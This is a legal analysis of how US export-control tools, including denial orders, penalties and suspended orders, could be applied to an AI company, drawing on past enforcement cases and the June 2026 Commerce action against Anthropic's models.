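No large American technology company appears to have received a temporary denial order in 2025 or 2026, over AI chips or anything else. Leniency at BIS does not explain this. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that penalties for export violations are rising.

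The nearest case involves Supermicro, a Californian maker of AI servers. In March 2026 the Department of Justice unsealed an indictment of three people accused of conspiring to divert servers containing advanced American AI technology to China. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used false documents, as well as dummy servers to mislead inspectors. One of the three, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a senior vice president and board member of Supermicro. If the allegations are true, the violations were clearly deliberate and covert.

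Supermicro itself was not a defendant, as it pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). It moved quickly to strengthen its compliance after the indictment, according to the National Law Review's *Super Micro’s Export Control Issues* (2026). BIS has not explained why it didn't seek a temporary denial order. It may have thought the arrests and new compliance measures had removed the danger, or may not have wanted to cut off a major supplier of AI servers.

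The government has used other tools against the rest of the AI chip trade. In November 2026 it put Megaspeed, the buyer of Nvidia chips, on the Entity List (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*), which it cannot do to an American company. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule on remote access as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. That rule applies to the whole industry. BIS is still renewing temporary orders against foreign airlines, including one against Ural Airlines of Russia listed in PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

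BIS can issue an order against a large AI company because section 766.24 covers any person, and it has already used that power against American companies in Quicksilver. But the three Wilmington companies in that case were obscure contractors, so an official seeking an order against a leading AI laboratory would have no precedent involving an American company of that size.

### If the company stops the offending exports

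The only issue at a renewal is whether the order should be extended to prevent an imminent violation. This is a serious problem for an official whose real aim is to stop training.

Suppose that after 1 March the AI company cuts off every foreign engineer's access to the restricted weights, hires outside auditors and gives BIS a full account of past releases. It keeps training its next model in Texas with American staff. By 21 August it can file evidence that it has made no unlicensed release for more than five months. BIS can't cite the continued training in response, because training is not an actual or imminent violation.

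Obeying the order also makes it harder for BIS to renew it. The order bars nearly all exports, so a company that complies would find it hard to commit another export violation, and BIS would have less reason to predict one. BIS also could not renew the order for a year, because that requires a pattern of apparent violations after the order began. The official has the strongest legal case against a company that keeps breaking the rules, but that company is also the least likely to give in to a demand about training.

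BIS would have some good replies. The likelihood test is based on past conduct, and five uneventful months under a denial order are weak evidence of what the company would do without one. In the Quicksilver case, 13 months had passed since the last export that BIS described, and the companies' later efforts to comply did not prevent a second renewal. BIS could also keep investigating and cite newly discovered past violations at each renewal.

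The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has gone further in the case of EMTRASUR, a Venezuelan cargo airline that had acquired a Boeing 747 from Mahan Airways. Argentina detained the aircraft in June 2022, and BIS issued its first order against the airline two months later. By January 2024 the aircraft was still in Argentina and an American court had transferred ownership to the United States, but BIS renewed the order. In the *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges* (2024), the Assistant Secretary cited Venezuelan attempts to get the aircraft back and noted that even refuelling it for the airline would break the rules.

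The order against EMTRASUR was renewed on the grounds that the airline was still about to commit a violation, although its aircraft had been grounded for 19 months. An AI company that has only closed some accounts might be found to be about to commit one too. But EMTRASUR did not oppose the renewal, so nobody tested the argument, and there was evidence that Venezuelans were still trying to recover the aircraft. An AI company with good lawyers would certainly contest a renewal, and could show that it had stopped trying to make the forbidden releases.

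BIS has also been more lenient with companies that stopped their violations. KPMG (2026) describes a manufacturer that made 18 unlicensed sales of brushes, worth about $400,000 in total, to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. The manufacturer said it had not known it needed a licence, and it stopped selling when BIS told it about the requirement. BIS settled the case for a fine and suspended all of it. Supermicro paid fines to settle an earlier export case in 2006. It had cooperated and set up a compliance programme before the government brought charges, Fortune (2026) reports. Neither company is a perfect comparison for one that had openly defied a letter, since the manufacturer's violations were closer to negligence.

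BIS could probably get one renewal against a company that had initially defied it, especially as the Assistant Secretary would be judging an order he or she had signed. A second renewal would be harder to get if the company had behaved well for a year. The official could send another letter with a wider licence requirement and wait for the company to break it, but by then the company would have auditors looking for that kind of mistake.

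A renewed order might put less pressure on the AI company than the original did. In the second Quicksilver renewal, BIS responded to better behaviour by limiting the order to items on the control list. Model weights are no longer on that list as such, and most of an AI company's ordinary software probably isn't either. If BIS narrowed the AI company's order in the same way, the company still could not ship advanced chips to its own data centres abroad, but it could resume much of its other foreign business while the training run in Texas continued.

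## What a denial order would stop at an AI company and what it would not

If the Assistant Secretary signs the order against the AI company on 1 March 2027, the order will probably have the full standard terms. According to BIS's *Penalties* page, temporary denial orders typically take away all of a company's export privileges. The company's lawyers will have to work out quickly which of its operations the order has made illegal.

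### The standard terms

BIS publishes the standard terms of a denial order in a supplement to Part 764. They bar the denied company from taking part in any transaction involving an item "exported or to be exported from the United States", or in "any other activity subject to the EAR". The examples include applying for a licence, negotiating, buying, using, storing, financing and benefiting "in any way". A transaction can therefore be barred even if someone else does the exporting and the company only benefits from it.

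The order also binds everyone else. Nobody may export or reexport items to the company, help it acquire items that have left or will leave the United States, or acquire exported items from it. Nobody may install, repair, test or otherwise service exported items that the company owns or controls. People in the United States may still obtain items from the company, unless they know or have reason to know that the items will be exported. Anyone who breaks these terms commits a violation, so the company's suppliers would also read the order closely.

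Nearly all of this applies only if an item is leaving the United States or has already left. The table shows what that means for an American company that trains its models in Texas.

| Operation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Letting foreign customers use a model hosted in the United States | Contested | The weights stay in the country, but some answers may be exports |
| Sending weights or unpublished software abroad | Barred | This is an export, even if it normally needs no licence |
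| Publishing weights for anyone to download | Allowed | Published software and technology are not subject to the EAR |
| Using or repairing chips that were shipped from the United States to an overseas data centre | Barred | The chips are exported items |
| Using overseas chips that have never been in the United States | Contested | The order mainly covers items exported from the United States |
| Showing unpublished code to foreign staff without green cards | Barred | This is a deemed export |
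| Importing chips made abroad | Allowed | An import is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer |
| Importing chips that left the United States for packaging | Contested | The chips have been exported once |
| Serving American customers | Allowed | Nothing leaves the country, unless a customer obtains an item in order to export it |
| Buying chips or renting computing power from American suppliers for use at home | Allowed | Nothing leaves the country |
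| Training on chips in the United States with American staff | Allowed | Nothing leaves the country |

### Foreign customers and files sent abroad

Copying weights to a server in Norway may need no licence today, but it would violate a denial order. So would emailing unpublished code to a research office in London. An American researcher could not take a work laptop to a conference in Vancouver, because taking an item out of the country "in any manner" is an export. Encrypting the files would not help, since the laptop itself is an item.

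The company could probably still publish its weights for anyone to download, because published software and technology are outside BIS's jurisdiction. An official who thinks the model is dangerous could therefore use the order to stop the company from sending a private copy to a Norwegian customer, but probably not to stop it from releasing the model to everyone.

Foreign customers who use a hosted model are a harder case. The company could rely on the 2009 and 2014 opinions in which BIS put remote computing services outside the EAR. But BIS would have a better argument under a denial order than under a licence requirement, because it would only have to show that the model's answer was an item within its jurisdiction, not that the answer contained software or technology that needed a licence. The model could still write a wedding speech for a customer in Paris, since a speech is neither software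 nor technology. If it wrote a new accounting program for the same customer, however, the company would appear to have sent software abroad, and the order makes no exception for harmless software.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers a similar theory about the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. It accepts that each output is "obviously released to a user" but objects that the letter targeted the models and did not mention individual outputs. That objection would not help a company under a denial order, because the order covers all of the company's exports and does not have to name them.

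BIS could also point to a December 2024 rule under which it classifies and controls a software key in the same way as the program the key gives access to. Foreign developers normally reach a hosted model with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer's account. BIS could call this a software key, but the company would reply that the API key opens an account on a service and does not unlock a copy of the model.

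The law is clearer for apps and coding tools that customers install on their own machines. The company could not supply these abroad unless they counted as published, which requires letting anyone redistribute them without restriction. It might try to keep its foreign customers by serving them only through a web browser, from servers in Virginia, and wait for BIS to object. If it cut them off instead, it could use the chips that had been serving them for training.

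### Overseas data centres

If the company's own chips in Norway had been shipped from the United States, the order would bar the company from using them and bar anyone else from repairing them for the company or buying them from it. Read literally, the order would even forbid the company to store them. The standard terms do not mention bringing items back to the United States, so the company would probably need permission for that too.

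A company under a denial order could not avoid it by renting chips abroad. A company that rents American-exported chips from a Norwegian operator is benefiting from a transaction in exported items, and the operator may be breaking the order by giving the company control of them. BIS has read the ban on servicing strictly, treating the refuelling of EMTRASUR's grounded aircraft as a violation. Any training in Norway would therefore have to move to chips in the United States or stop.

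Chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Norway were never exported from the United States, so BIS has jurisdiction over them only in certain cases. Some of those cases depend on where the chips are going or who will use them.

BIS used to exempt many foreign-made chips from denial orders. BIS's *The Denied Persons List* reproduces the standard terms for orders issued after August 2002, which allowed transactions where the only items subject to the EAR were foreign-made direct products of American technology. Today's standard terms have no such clause, so if BIS has jurisdiction over a new batch of Taiwanese chips, nobody may ship it to Norway for a company under a denial order.

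The order is less clear about chips already installed there. Its wording on use refers to items exported from the United States, which does not describe these chips, so the company could argue that it may keep running the data centre. But the order also bans servicing the company's equipment "of whatever origin" if the work involves an item exported from the United States, such as a spare part.

### Chips bought and used in the United States

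A chip in a Texas warehouse is subject to the EAR, and the order forbids anyone to "export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)" such an item to the company. A sale from one Texas company to another is not an in-country transfer, because BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines the term as a change of end use or end user "within the same foreign country". If Nvidia sells the company 50,000 chips for its Texas data centre, it has not exported, reexported or transferred them in the sense the order uses.

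The rest of the order supports this reading. It restricts people who obtain items from the denied company inside the United States only if the items are going abroad. BIS evidently considered domestic dealings when it drafted the standard terms and chose not to ban them all.

BIS similarly says that the Entity List does not prohibit the sale of commodities to listed parties in the United States, though it warns sellers about deemed exports and about buyers who intend to take the goods abroad. It does not seem to have published an equivalent statement about denied persons. The two measures work differently, so the comparison helps the company but does not settle the question for denial orders.

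The company could therefore keep buying chips for use in Texas, renting servers from American cloud providers and paying technicians for repairs. But a supplier could face penalties if it delivered chips to Texas with reason to know that they would end up in Norway, so it would probably want a written promise that the chips would stay in the United States. Some suppliers might still decide that the sale was too risky.

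A denial order mostly would not stop chip imports either. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, so a shipment from Taiwan to Texas is not one. But if the company took delivery of a server at a factory in Mexico, BIS might say the seller had made an in-country transfer. The company could avoid this argument by taking delivery in Texas.

The order is harder to apply to a chip that leaves the United States and comes back. For example, a chip might be made in Arizona, packaged in Taiwan, and returned to Texas in a server. The order forbids anyone to help the company acquire an item that "has been or will be exported from the United States", and part of this server has been. The company would argue that the bare chip that left Arizona and the server that arrived in Texas are different items. The standard terms don't resolve this. If BIS won the argument, the order could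 reduce the company's domestic supply of new chips, but the company would still have the ones it had already installed.

### "Any other activity subject to the EAR"

An official who wanted the order to cover training would rely on this phrase. All items in the United States are subject to the EAR, including the chips in Texas and the code that runs on them. The official could argue that training a model with those items is an activity subject to the EAR, and that the order therefore forbids it.

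Some of BIS's own language would help an official who wants to keep the company away from chips in Texas. BIS's *Penalties* page says that a denial stops a person from taking part in "any transaction subject to the EAR", without mentioning exports. An older BIS web page similarly refers to "any activity". Part 764 says that a denial order may be one that "restricts access by named persons to items subject to the EAR". The chips are such items, so this may be the best text for the official.

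The argument has serious problems, though. The EAR lists the activities subject to it, and training is not on the list. One of the list's two entries covers certain work by Americans on weapons of mass destruction and for foreign military intelligence. The other covers activities prohibited by an order issued under the EAR, including a denial order. Relying on the second entry is circular here, because the order forbids activities subject to the EAR, and training would be subject to the EAR only if the order already forbade it.

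The wide reading would also make most of the order redundant. If the order already covered everything the company did with any item in the country, it would not need to refer to items "exported or to be exported." BIS can hardly have intended to stop the company from running an office, but the wide reading would do that, because ordinary items such as desks and coffee machines are also subject to the EAR.

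BIS has described such orders more narrowly in practice. BIS's *Commerce Department Denies Export Privileges of Package Forwarding Company USGoBuy* (2024) says its order barred the Oregon company from taking part in exports from the United States. In a Federal Register order based on Nikolay Goltsev's criminal conviction, BIS left the phrase out of the opening clause. The omission suggests BIS doesn't rely on the phrase much, though an official could answer that it must add something when BIS includes it.

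With the second renewal in the Quicksilver case, BIS intended to relax the order by limiting it to items on the Commerce Control List. But the text printed in the Federal Register (2023) bars the three companies from taking part in "any other activity involving an item listed on the Commerce Control List". Advanced AI chips are on that list, so the same sentence in an order against the AI company would literally forbid it from training on those chips in Texas.

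The company would have a good argument that the change did not add a ban on domestic work. The Assistant Secretary described the change as a narrowing, and explained that the order was meant to warn people against dealing with the three companies in connection with exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Still, executives who face prison for a wilful violation might not want to be the first to test that argument, and an official could take advantage of their caution by leaving the wording vague.

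### Narrower orders, permissions and related companies

BIS can depart from the standard terms, but the only non-standard orders Part 764 mentions are those "narrower in scope". An official could not simply add a sentence forbidding the company to train models in Texas.

A narrower order might still suit an official who cares mainly about training. BIS could limit it to unpublished technology and source code for developing AI models. The company's foreign researchers and overseas laboratories would lose access to this material, while its foreign customers would be largely unaffected. BIS could instead exempt research staff, so that the order hurt the company's sales without interfering with its safety work.

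BIS can also make exceptions after issuing an order. Its Office of Exporter Services may authorise particular dealings after consulting the enforcement staff. The company can apply, and so can anyone who wants to deal with it, such as a Norwegian hospital that depended on the model. BIS could also let a Canadian engineer fix a security flaw. An official could use these permissions in negotiations by offering to restore one part of the business at a time.

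If the company moved its foreign business into another company to avoid the order, BIS could add that company to the order as a related person. BIS includes companies that became related only after the order, so setting up a new Irish subsidiary afterward would not help. The subsidiary could appeal only on whether it is related and whether adding it is justified to prevent evasion.

US Prototype was a related person in the Quicksilver case. The Bureau of Industry and Security found a shared mailbox, shared officers, and a US Prototype bank account that gave the company's trading name as Rapid Cut. An AI company's wholly owned subsidiaries would be almost as easy to connect to it.

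Naming a large cloud provider that had invested in the AI company would be much more aggressive. The provider might fit the definition because of its business connection, but BIS would need some reason to think it would help the company evade the order. The provider would also lose its own export privileges. This would disrupt far more than one laboratory, and the official would probably need support from well above BIS.

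### Defence licences and federal contracts

Part 764 lists some of the consequences a denial order can have outside BIS. The State Department may not issue licences for exporting defence articles or services to anyone whose export privileges BIS has denied. An AI company that supplied software to allied armed forces could therefore lose that business even where the State Department, not BIS, controlled the export. This would not affect its training runs at home.

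The loss of federal contracts could matter more, because it would reduce the company's American revenue, which the order does not otherwise affect. The Defense Department and other agencies may suspend a company from federal contracting because of export control violations, but suspension is not automatic. A temporary denial order is also based on a violation that BIS expects, so an agency would probably want to cite something the company had already done, such as giving foreign engineers access to the weights in defiance of BIS's letter. An agency that relied on the company's models might prefer not to look for grounds to suspend it.

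### Foreign researchers

The order would slow training in Texas most directly by taking foreign researchers off the work, since they may be writing the code for the training run. Losing customers would also reduce the company's income, and losing overseas chips would reduce its computing power.

The order would stop the company from showing its Canadian engineer any of its unpublished code, most of which it could previously share without a licence. BIS counts a deemed export as an export, so the company would probably fail if it argued that code which stays in San Francisco has not been "exported from the United States".

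The company would not have to dismiss the engineer. BIS's *Exports of Shotguns to Canada* FAQ page, which also covers deemed exports, says the EAR does not regulate the hiring of foreign nationals. The engineer could work with published code or on research that the company intended to publish, but the exemption for such research does not let the company share its secret code to help with it. It is uncertain whether the engineer could use the company's own coding models, just as it is for foreign customers, because a model's answer may contain unpublished source code.

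There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share of frontier AI researchers who would be affected. Figures for foreign-born researchers would be too high, because naturalised citizens, green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum are exempt. The share may matter less than who the people are. A team of 200 could probably manage without 20 junior engineers, but it might struggle if the only two people who understood its training software were on work visas.

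The company would at least know which employees to exclude. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the June 2026 directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic cut off every customer instead of trying to sort them by nationality, but employees are easier to sort because an employer has to check their right to work. Separating their work would be harder, because engineers share code, messages and meetings. The company would have to divide all of these between people who could see unpublished technology and people who could not, and training might slow down or pause for a few weeks while it did so.

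After that, the company could train models with its American staff and green-card holders, and recruit more of them, but it might have trouble keeping its other employees. The order applies only to the denied company and anyone BIS adds to it, so a rival laboratory could hire the Canadian engineer, visa rules permitting, and show the engineer its own code on the first day. An engineer barred from the main project for 180 days, with a renewal possible, would have a good reason to leave and might not come back when the order ended.

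## Fines, settlements and suspended denial orders

BIS issues a temporary denial order to prevent violations. BIS can also punish the AI company for past violations, such as letting foreign engineers keep working on the restricted weights after the letter arrived. The usual punishment is a fine. BIS can add a denial order to the fine and suspend the order for some years, as long as the company meets certain conditions. For an official who wants to stop training, a suspended order may work better than a temporary one because it can last for years without renewal.

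### Civil and criminal penalties

Besides fines and export bans, the U.S. Code lists a third civil penalty, the loss of export licences, which also requires notice and the chance of a hearing. Losing licences would matter more to an AI company that needs them to ship advanced chips to its data centres abroad than to one that has none.

The maximum fine is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed amount per violation, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed amount at $300,000, and the government is supposed to adjust it for inflation every year. But it was still at its January 2025 level of $374,474 in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* attributes the missed adjustment to a government shutdown, which kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics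 from publishing the October 2025 inflation index needed for the calculation. In April 2026 the White House budget office told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts.

The criminal fine for a wilful violation is at most $1 million, which is less than the civil fine for any large transaction. After a conviction, however, BIS can also deny the company's export privileges for up to ten years from the date of conviction. The company must also forfeit any property it used to commit the violation, the proceeds, and the technology it exported.

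Forfeiture could affect training more directly than any civil penalty. If the company wilfully copied restricted weights from Texas to Norway, prosecutors might seek forfeiture of the servers that sent them. A judge would probably hesitate to order forfeiture of a whole data centre because one machine in it sent a file. Only the Justice Department, not BIS, could bring such a case. It would have to prove wilfulness beyond reasonable doubt, and the training run would probably be over by then.

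### Two sums

Suppose BIS proves 1,000 violations, none of them involving much money. At $374,474 each, the maximum fine is about $374 million.

If the company ships $2 billion of chips abroad without a required licence, the maximum fine is twice their value, or $4 billion, whether they went in one shipment or in a hundred shipments of $20 million each. The number of violations matters only when a transaction is worth less than $187,237, because the fixed amount is then larger than twice the transaction's value.

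Leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic take in tens of billions of dollars a year. The table compares the two fines with annual revenue of $50 billion, or about $137 million a day. It also includes a bill before the U.S. Congress, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, which would raise the maximum fine to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction.

| Violations | Maximum fine today | Revenue equivalent | Maximum under the bill | Revenue equivalent |
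|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 small ones | $374 million | Under 3 days | $1.2 billion | 9 days |
| $2 billion of unlicensed chips | $4 billion | 29 days | $8 billion | 58 days |

Such a company could pay either fine and continue training. The smaller fine would barely affect its finances. The larger one would hurt, especially if the company was already spending more than it earned, but few AI companies are likely to ship $2 billion of chips illegally.

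David Peters, the BIS Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that the fines "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". Peters (2026) pointed out in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the fixed maximum for breaking the rules on arms exports is about $1.2 million, the figure the bill would adopt. According to CSIS, legislation to raise the fines was still pending in September 2026.

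Congress is also considering a bill that would give BIS ten years to bring a case instead of the usual five. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44–0 in April to send it to the full House, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The change would help an official searching an AI company's past for violations, although most of these companies were not exporting much ten years ago.

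### Counting violations when the export is access to a model

Unlike a shipment of chips, access to a model often has no invoice or date, so it is hard to count violations or determine what each was worth.

Suppose the company defies BIS's letter for ten working days, and 200 foreign engineers each open 50 restricted files on each of those days. BIS could count the violations in several ways.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum at $374,474 each |
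|---|---|---|
| The decision to defy the letter | 1 | $374,474 |
| Each engineer | 200 | $75 million |
| Each engineer on each day | 2,000 | $749 million |
| Each file opened | 100,000 | $37 billion |

The statute allows a fine "for each violation" but does not specify which of these is right. An export to a person seems the most natural unit for a deemed export, which would favour the second or third row. The company would argue that an engineer who has already seen the weights learns nothing new by opening them again the next day. BIS could reply that the weights of a model in training change every day.

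The value of the transaction is just as uncertain. BIS describes how it determines this value in settled cases in its *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases*. Investigators start with invoices, customs declarations and similar documents. If those do not give a value, investigators may use the market value of the items, the economic benefit to the company, or both. For leased items, they generally use the value of the lease.

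When an engineer opens a file, there is no invoice to show what the transaction was worth. The company would probably argue that its benefit was the engineer's work. For someone on $500,000 a year, ten days' work is worth roughly $20,000, so the maximum fine would be the fixed amount of $374,474. BIS could instead use the market value of the weights. If it put that at $5 billion, the maximum fine for a single violation would be twice that, or $10 billion. This seems too high, since the engineer read the weights and did not buy them, but the guidance allows BIS to consider the market value of the items. BIS does not appear to have published a case in which it valued model weights.

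If a foreign customer pays $20 for a month's use of a model, twice the value is only $40, so the larger fixed amount of about $374,000 applies. A million such customers would raise the maximum penalty to $374 billion. BIS would first have to establish that using a model from abroad is an export, which is doubtful. Even then, no sensible official would seek that sum, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines.

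The theoretical maximum is a poor estimate of what an AI company would pay for giving people access to a model. The actual figure would depend on BIS's guidance and a negotiation.

### How BIS sets a fine

The Office of Export Enforcement can close a case, send a warning letter, or refer the matter to the Justice Department instead of seeking a fine. Careless, isolated mistakes often end with no action or a warning. In more serious but not egregious cases, the office may settle for a suspended denial order with compliance conditions and no fine.

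When the office does want a fine, it weighs a list of factors, several of which would count against an AI company that openly defied a letter. The company would have broken the rules deliberately, with senior managers' approval, after BIS had told it that the conduct was illegal. The office may also expect more of a large company with experience of exporting. In its favour, the company would have hidden nothing, and it could still fix the problem and cooperate with investigators.

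Under the guidance, another factor is harm to national security "caused by the conduct giving rise to the apparent violation", which here is the release of weights to foreign engineers. BIS could say that releasing the weights of a model capable of designing weapons was worse than releasing ordinary software. But an official might also want to punish the company for training another, dangerous model in Texas, and BIS would struggle to justify a larger fine on that ground.

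The guidance applies to settlements but does not entitle the company to one. BIS may seek a heavier penalty if the case goes to a hearing.

### Why most cases settle

BIS normally begins by showing the company a proposed charging letter, which sets out the violations it could charge. The two sides then negotiate. If they agree, the Assistant Secretary signs an order that ends the case. The company cannot appeal the order or reopen the case.

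A company has good reason to settle before BIS files charges with an administrative law judge, because in those settlements BIS will generally charge only the most serious violation in each transaction. If the talks fail, BIS can add every other charge the facts support. A company whose engineer had unlicensed access to model weights might then face three charges if it also kept no record of the access and gave BIS a misleading account of it.

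A hearing also has drawbacks for a company. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings*, the judge does not have to follow court rules of evidence. As in an appeal against a temporary order, the judge can normally only recommend a decision to the Under Secretary. The public can read the charging letter before the case is decided, but most other papers, including the company's defence, stay closed until the end.

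BIS also has reason to settle, because a contested case takes up the time of agents who already have too many cases. If BIS served a charging letter on 1 March 2027, the company would have until 31 March to answer. The rules give the judge and the Under Secretary a year from the answer to decide the case, and the judge can extend that for good cause, so the decision might not come until the end of March 2028 or later.

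An AI company might find that delay useful. While the case continued, it could keep training models, and it could keep exporting whatever the law allowed unless BIS also had a temporary denial order in force. A company that expected to finish its next model in six months might prefer a long hearing and a large fine to a quick settlement with awkward conditions.

### Applied Materials, Seagate and Cadence

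In February 2026, Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chip factory machines, agreed to pay a penalty of about $252 million. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), it had sent ion implanters to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then to a Chinese customer on the Entity List, without a licence. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* identifies the customer as the chipmaker SMIC and lists 56 shipments worth about $126 million.

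The fine was the statutory maximum, based on the value of the transactions. At the fixed amount per violation, Applied Materials would have paid only $21 million for its 56 violations. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a misunderstanding of the regulations, but this did not reduce the fine. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* calls a maximum fine uncommon, since most companies pay less and often much less.

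The fine was roughly three days' sales for Applied Materials, which has annual revenue of about $28 billion. The other terms may worry the company more. It has to audit its compliance programme twice, and BIS attached a three-year suspended denial order. If BIS activated the order, it would do the company severe damage, because most of its customers are abroad.

In April 2023 the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for shipping more than seven million drives to the Chinese company Huawei. This is the largest fine BIS has imposed without parallel penalties from other departments. The drives were worth over $1.1 billion and the maximum fine was twice their value, or more than $2.2 billion, so Seagate's fine was about 14 per cent of the maximum. BIS let Seagate pay $15 million a quarter over five years, required audits and imposed a five-year suspended denial order.

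The software company Cadence paid BIS $95 million in 2025 for supplying chip-design tools to a Chinese military university that was on the Entity List under another name. Cadence also pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, and its penalties totaled more than $140 million. Its case is probably the closest of these to an AI company's, because some of its exports were software that customers could download.

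All three companies stayed in business and kept exporting. Peters told Congress that BIS's enforcement work produced $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties in all of fiscal year 2025. That is about a day and a half of revenue for an AI company that takes in $50 billion a year.

Part 764, *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to make payment of a fine a condition of a company's export licences and other export privileges for up to two years. BIS can also suspend part of a fine and collect it later if the company breaks the conditions of the suspension.

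### Activating a suspended denial order

A suspended denial order works like a suspended prison sentence. BIS imposes the ban but does not enforce it during a probation period, as long as the company meets the settlement's conditions. The Under Secretary could also impose a suspended order after a hearing, so a company cannot always avoid one by refusing to settle.

If BIS thinks the company has broken a condition, it applies to the official who signed the order. The Assistant Secretary signs orders for settlements reached before charges. BIS must notify the company, but there is no new hearing before a judge, and the official decides how much opportunity the company gets to respond.

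Activating a suspended denial order is much easier for BIS than renewing a temporary one, because BIS only has to show that the company has broken a condition, not that another violation is imminent. A late audit might be enough, even if the company had exported nothing illegal since the settlement.

Settlement conditions usually concern export compliance, such as completing audits, training staff and committing no further violations. An official might want to add a halt to model training, but that would be very different from anything in the Applied Materials or Seagate settlements.

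BIS rarely activates these orders, but USGoBuy, a parcel forwarder in Oregon, did lose its export privileges. The company's warehouse received goods that foreign customers had bought from American online shops and repacked them for export. In June 2021 it settled a case over two alleged unlicensed exports of rifle scopes, to China and the United Arab Emirates. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it accepted a three-year suspended denial order and agreed to have its compliance audited and to correct any violations the audit found.

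The audit found serious weaknesses and apparent violations that occurred after the settlement. USGoBuy did not fix the problems, and in 2023 BIS denied its export privileges for three years. Matthew Axelrod, then Assistant Secretary, warned other companies that they too could "lose the ability to export at all". An AI company under a similar settlement would have to give auditors its access logs, so it might well pay for an audit that produces evidence against it.

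Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg thought this was BIS's first denial order of this kind in more than five years. The previous one was against ZTE.

### ZTE

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, bought American parts for years and supplied Iran with equipment containing them, despite the US embargo. It also shipped goods to North Korea and misled American investigators about its business with Iran. BIS counted 380 violations.

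In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty in a federal court in Texas and agreed to civil and criminal penalties of up to $1.19 billion. BIS's share was $661 million, of which it suspended $300 million. ZTE also accepted a seven-year denial order, which BIS suspended on condition that the company kept to the settlement and told the truth.

ZTE had assured BIS that it was disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. In March 2018 it admitted that this was largely untrue. It had dismissed four senior people, but it had not sent letters of reprimand to the other 35 or cut their bonuses as promised. BIS activated the denial order on 15 April 2018 because of these false statements, and did not accuse ZTE of a new illegal shipment. The order cut off the company's access to American goods and was to run until March 2025.

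Many of ZTE's phones used Qualcomm processors and ran Google's version of Android, and its network equipment also contained American components. The order barred suppliers from exporting any of this to ZTE or helping it maintain what it had. On 9 May, 24 days after the order, ZTE announced that its main operating activities had ceased.

President Trump said a few days later that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE back into business. In June BIS announced a new settlement. ZTE had to pay another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, which BIS could take if the company broke the terms. It also had to replace its board and senior leadership within 30 days and pay for a team of compliance coordinators, chosen by and answerable to BIS, for ten years. BIS replaced the old denial order with a ten-year one and suspended that too. It lifted the ban on 13 July, after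 ZTE deposited the escrow money. The Senate voted to restore the ban, but Congress dropped that provision from the final bill.

In less than three months, ZTE, a company with about 75,000 employees, gave up its leadership, a large amount of money and some control over its own affairs. An official could take encouragement from this, since a company that would do all that might also agree to stop training a model. But ZTE got its relief partly because Trump, who was negotiating with China over trade at the time, and Xi both wanted it to.

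The more important difference is that ZTE's factories were in China, so every American component had to be exported to reach them. The order stopped those exports, and ZTE soon lacked the parts to build its products. An American AI company with a data centre in Texas can get chips, rented servers and repairs from American suppliers, and the standard order doesn't restrict most of those transactions.

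ZTE needed new chips for every phone it made, whereas an AI company uses the same chips for years. If nervous suppliers stopped delivering, the AI company could keep training on the chips it already had. Its next model might be smaller or later than planned, but the company would not have to close within a month.

An AI company that trained mainly in Norway, on chips shipped from the United States, would be much closer to ZTE's position. But it could move the training to Texas if it found enough computing power there, whereas ZTE had no comparable alternative.

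## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic

No American AI company has suffered a collapse like ZTE's. The closest case is Anthropic, which took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline in June 2026 after the Commerce Department sent it an "is informed" letter backed by a threat of penalties. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could have either model but, unlike a denial order, left its other export privileges intact. Commerce withdrew the requirement after 18 days.

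### From launch to shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model called Mythos to a small group of companies. It was unusually good at finding security holes in software, which could help those companies repair their systems but could also help hackers break into them. On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence.

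Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials considered export controls at that point but held off when Anthropic cut off the company. There is no sign that Anthropic knew officials were considering export controls, so it may have cut off the company simply because it was asked to.

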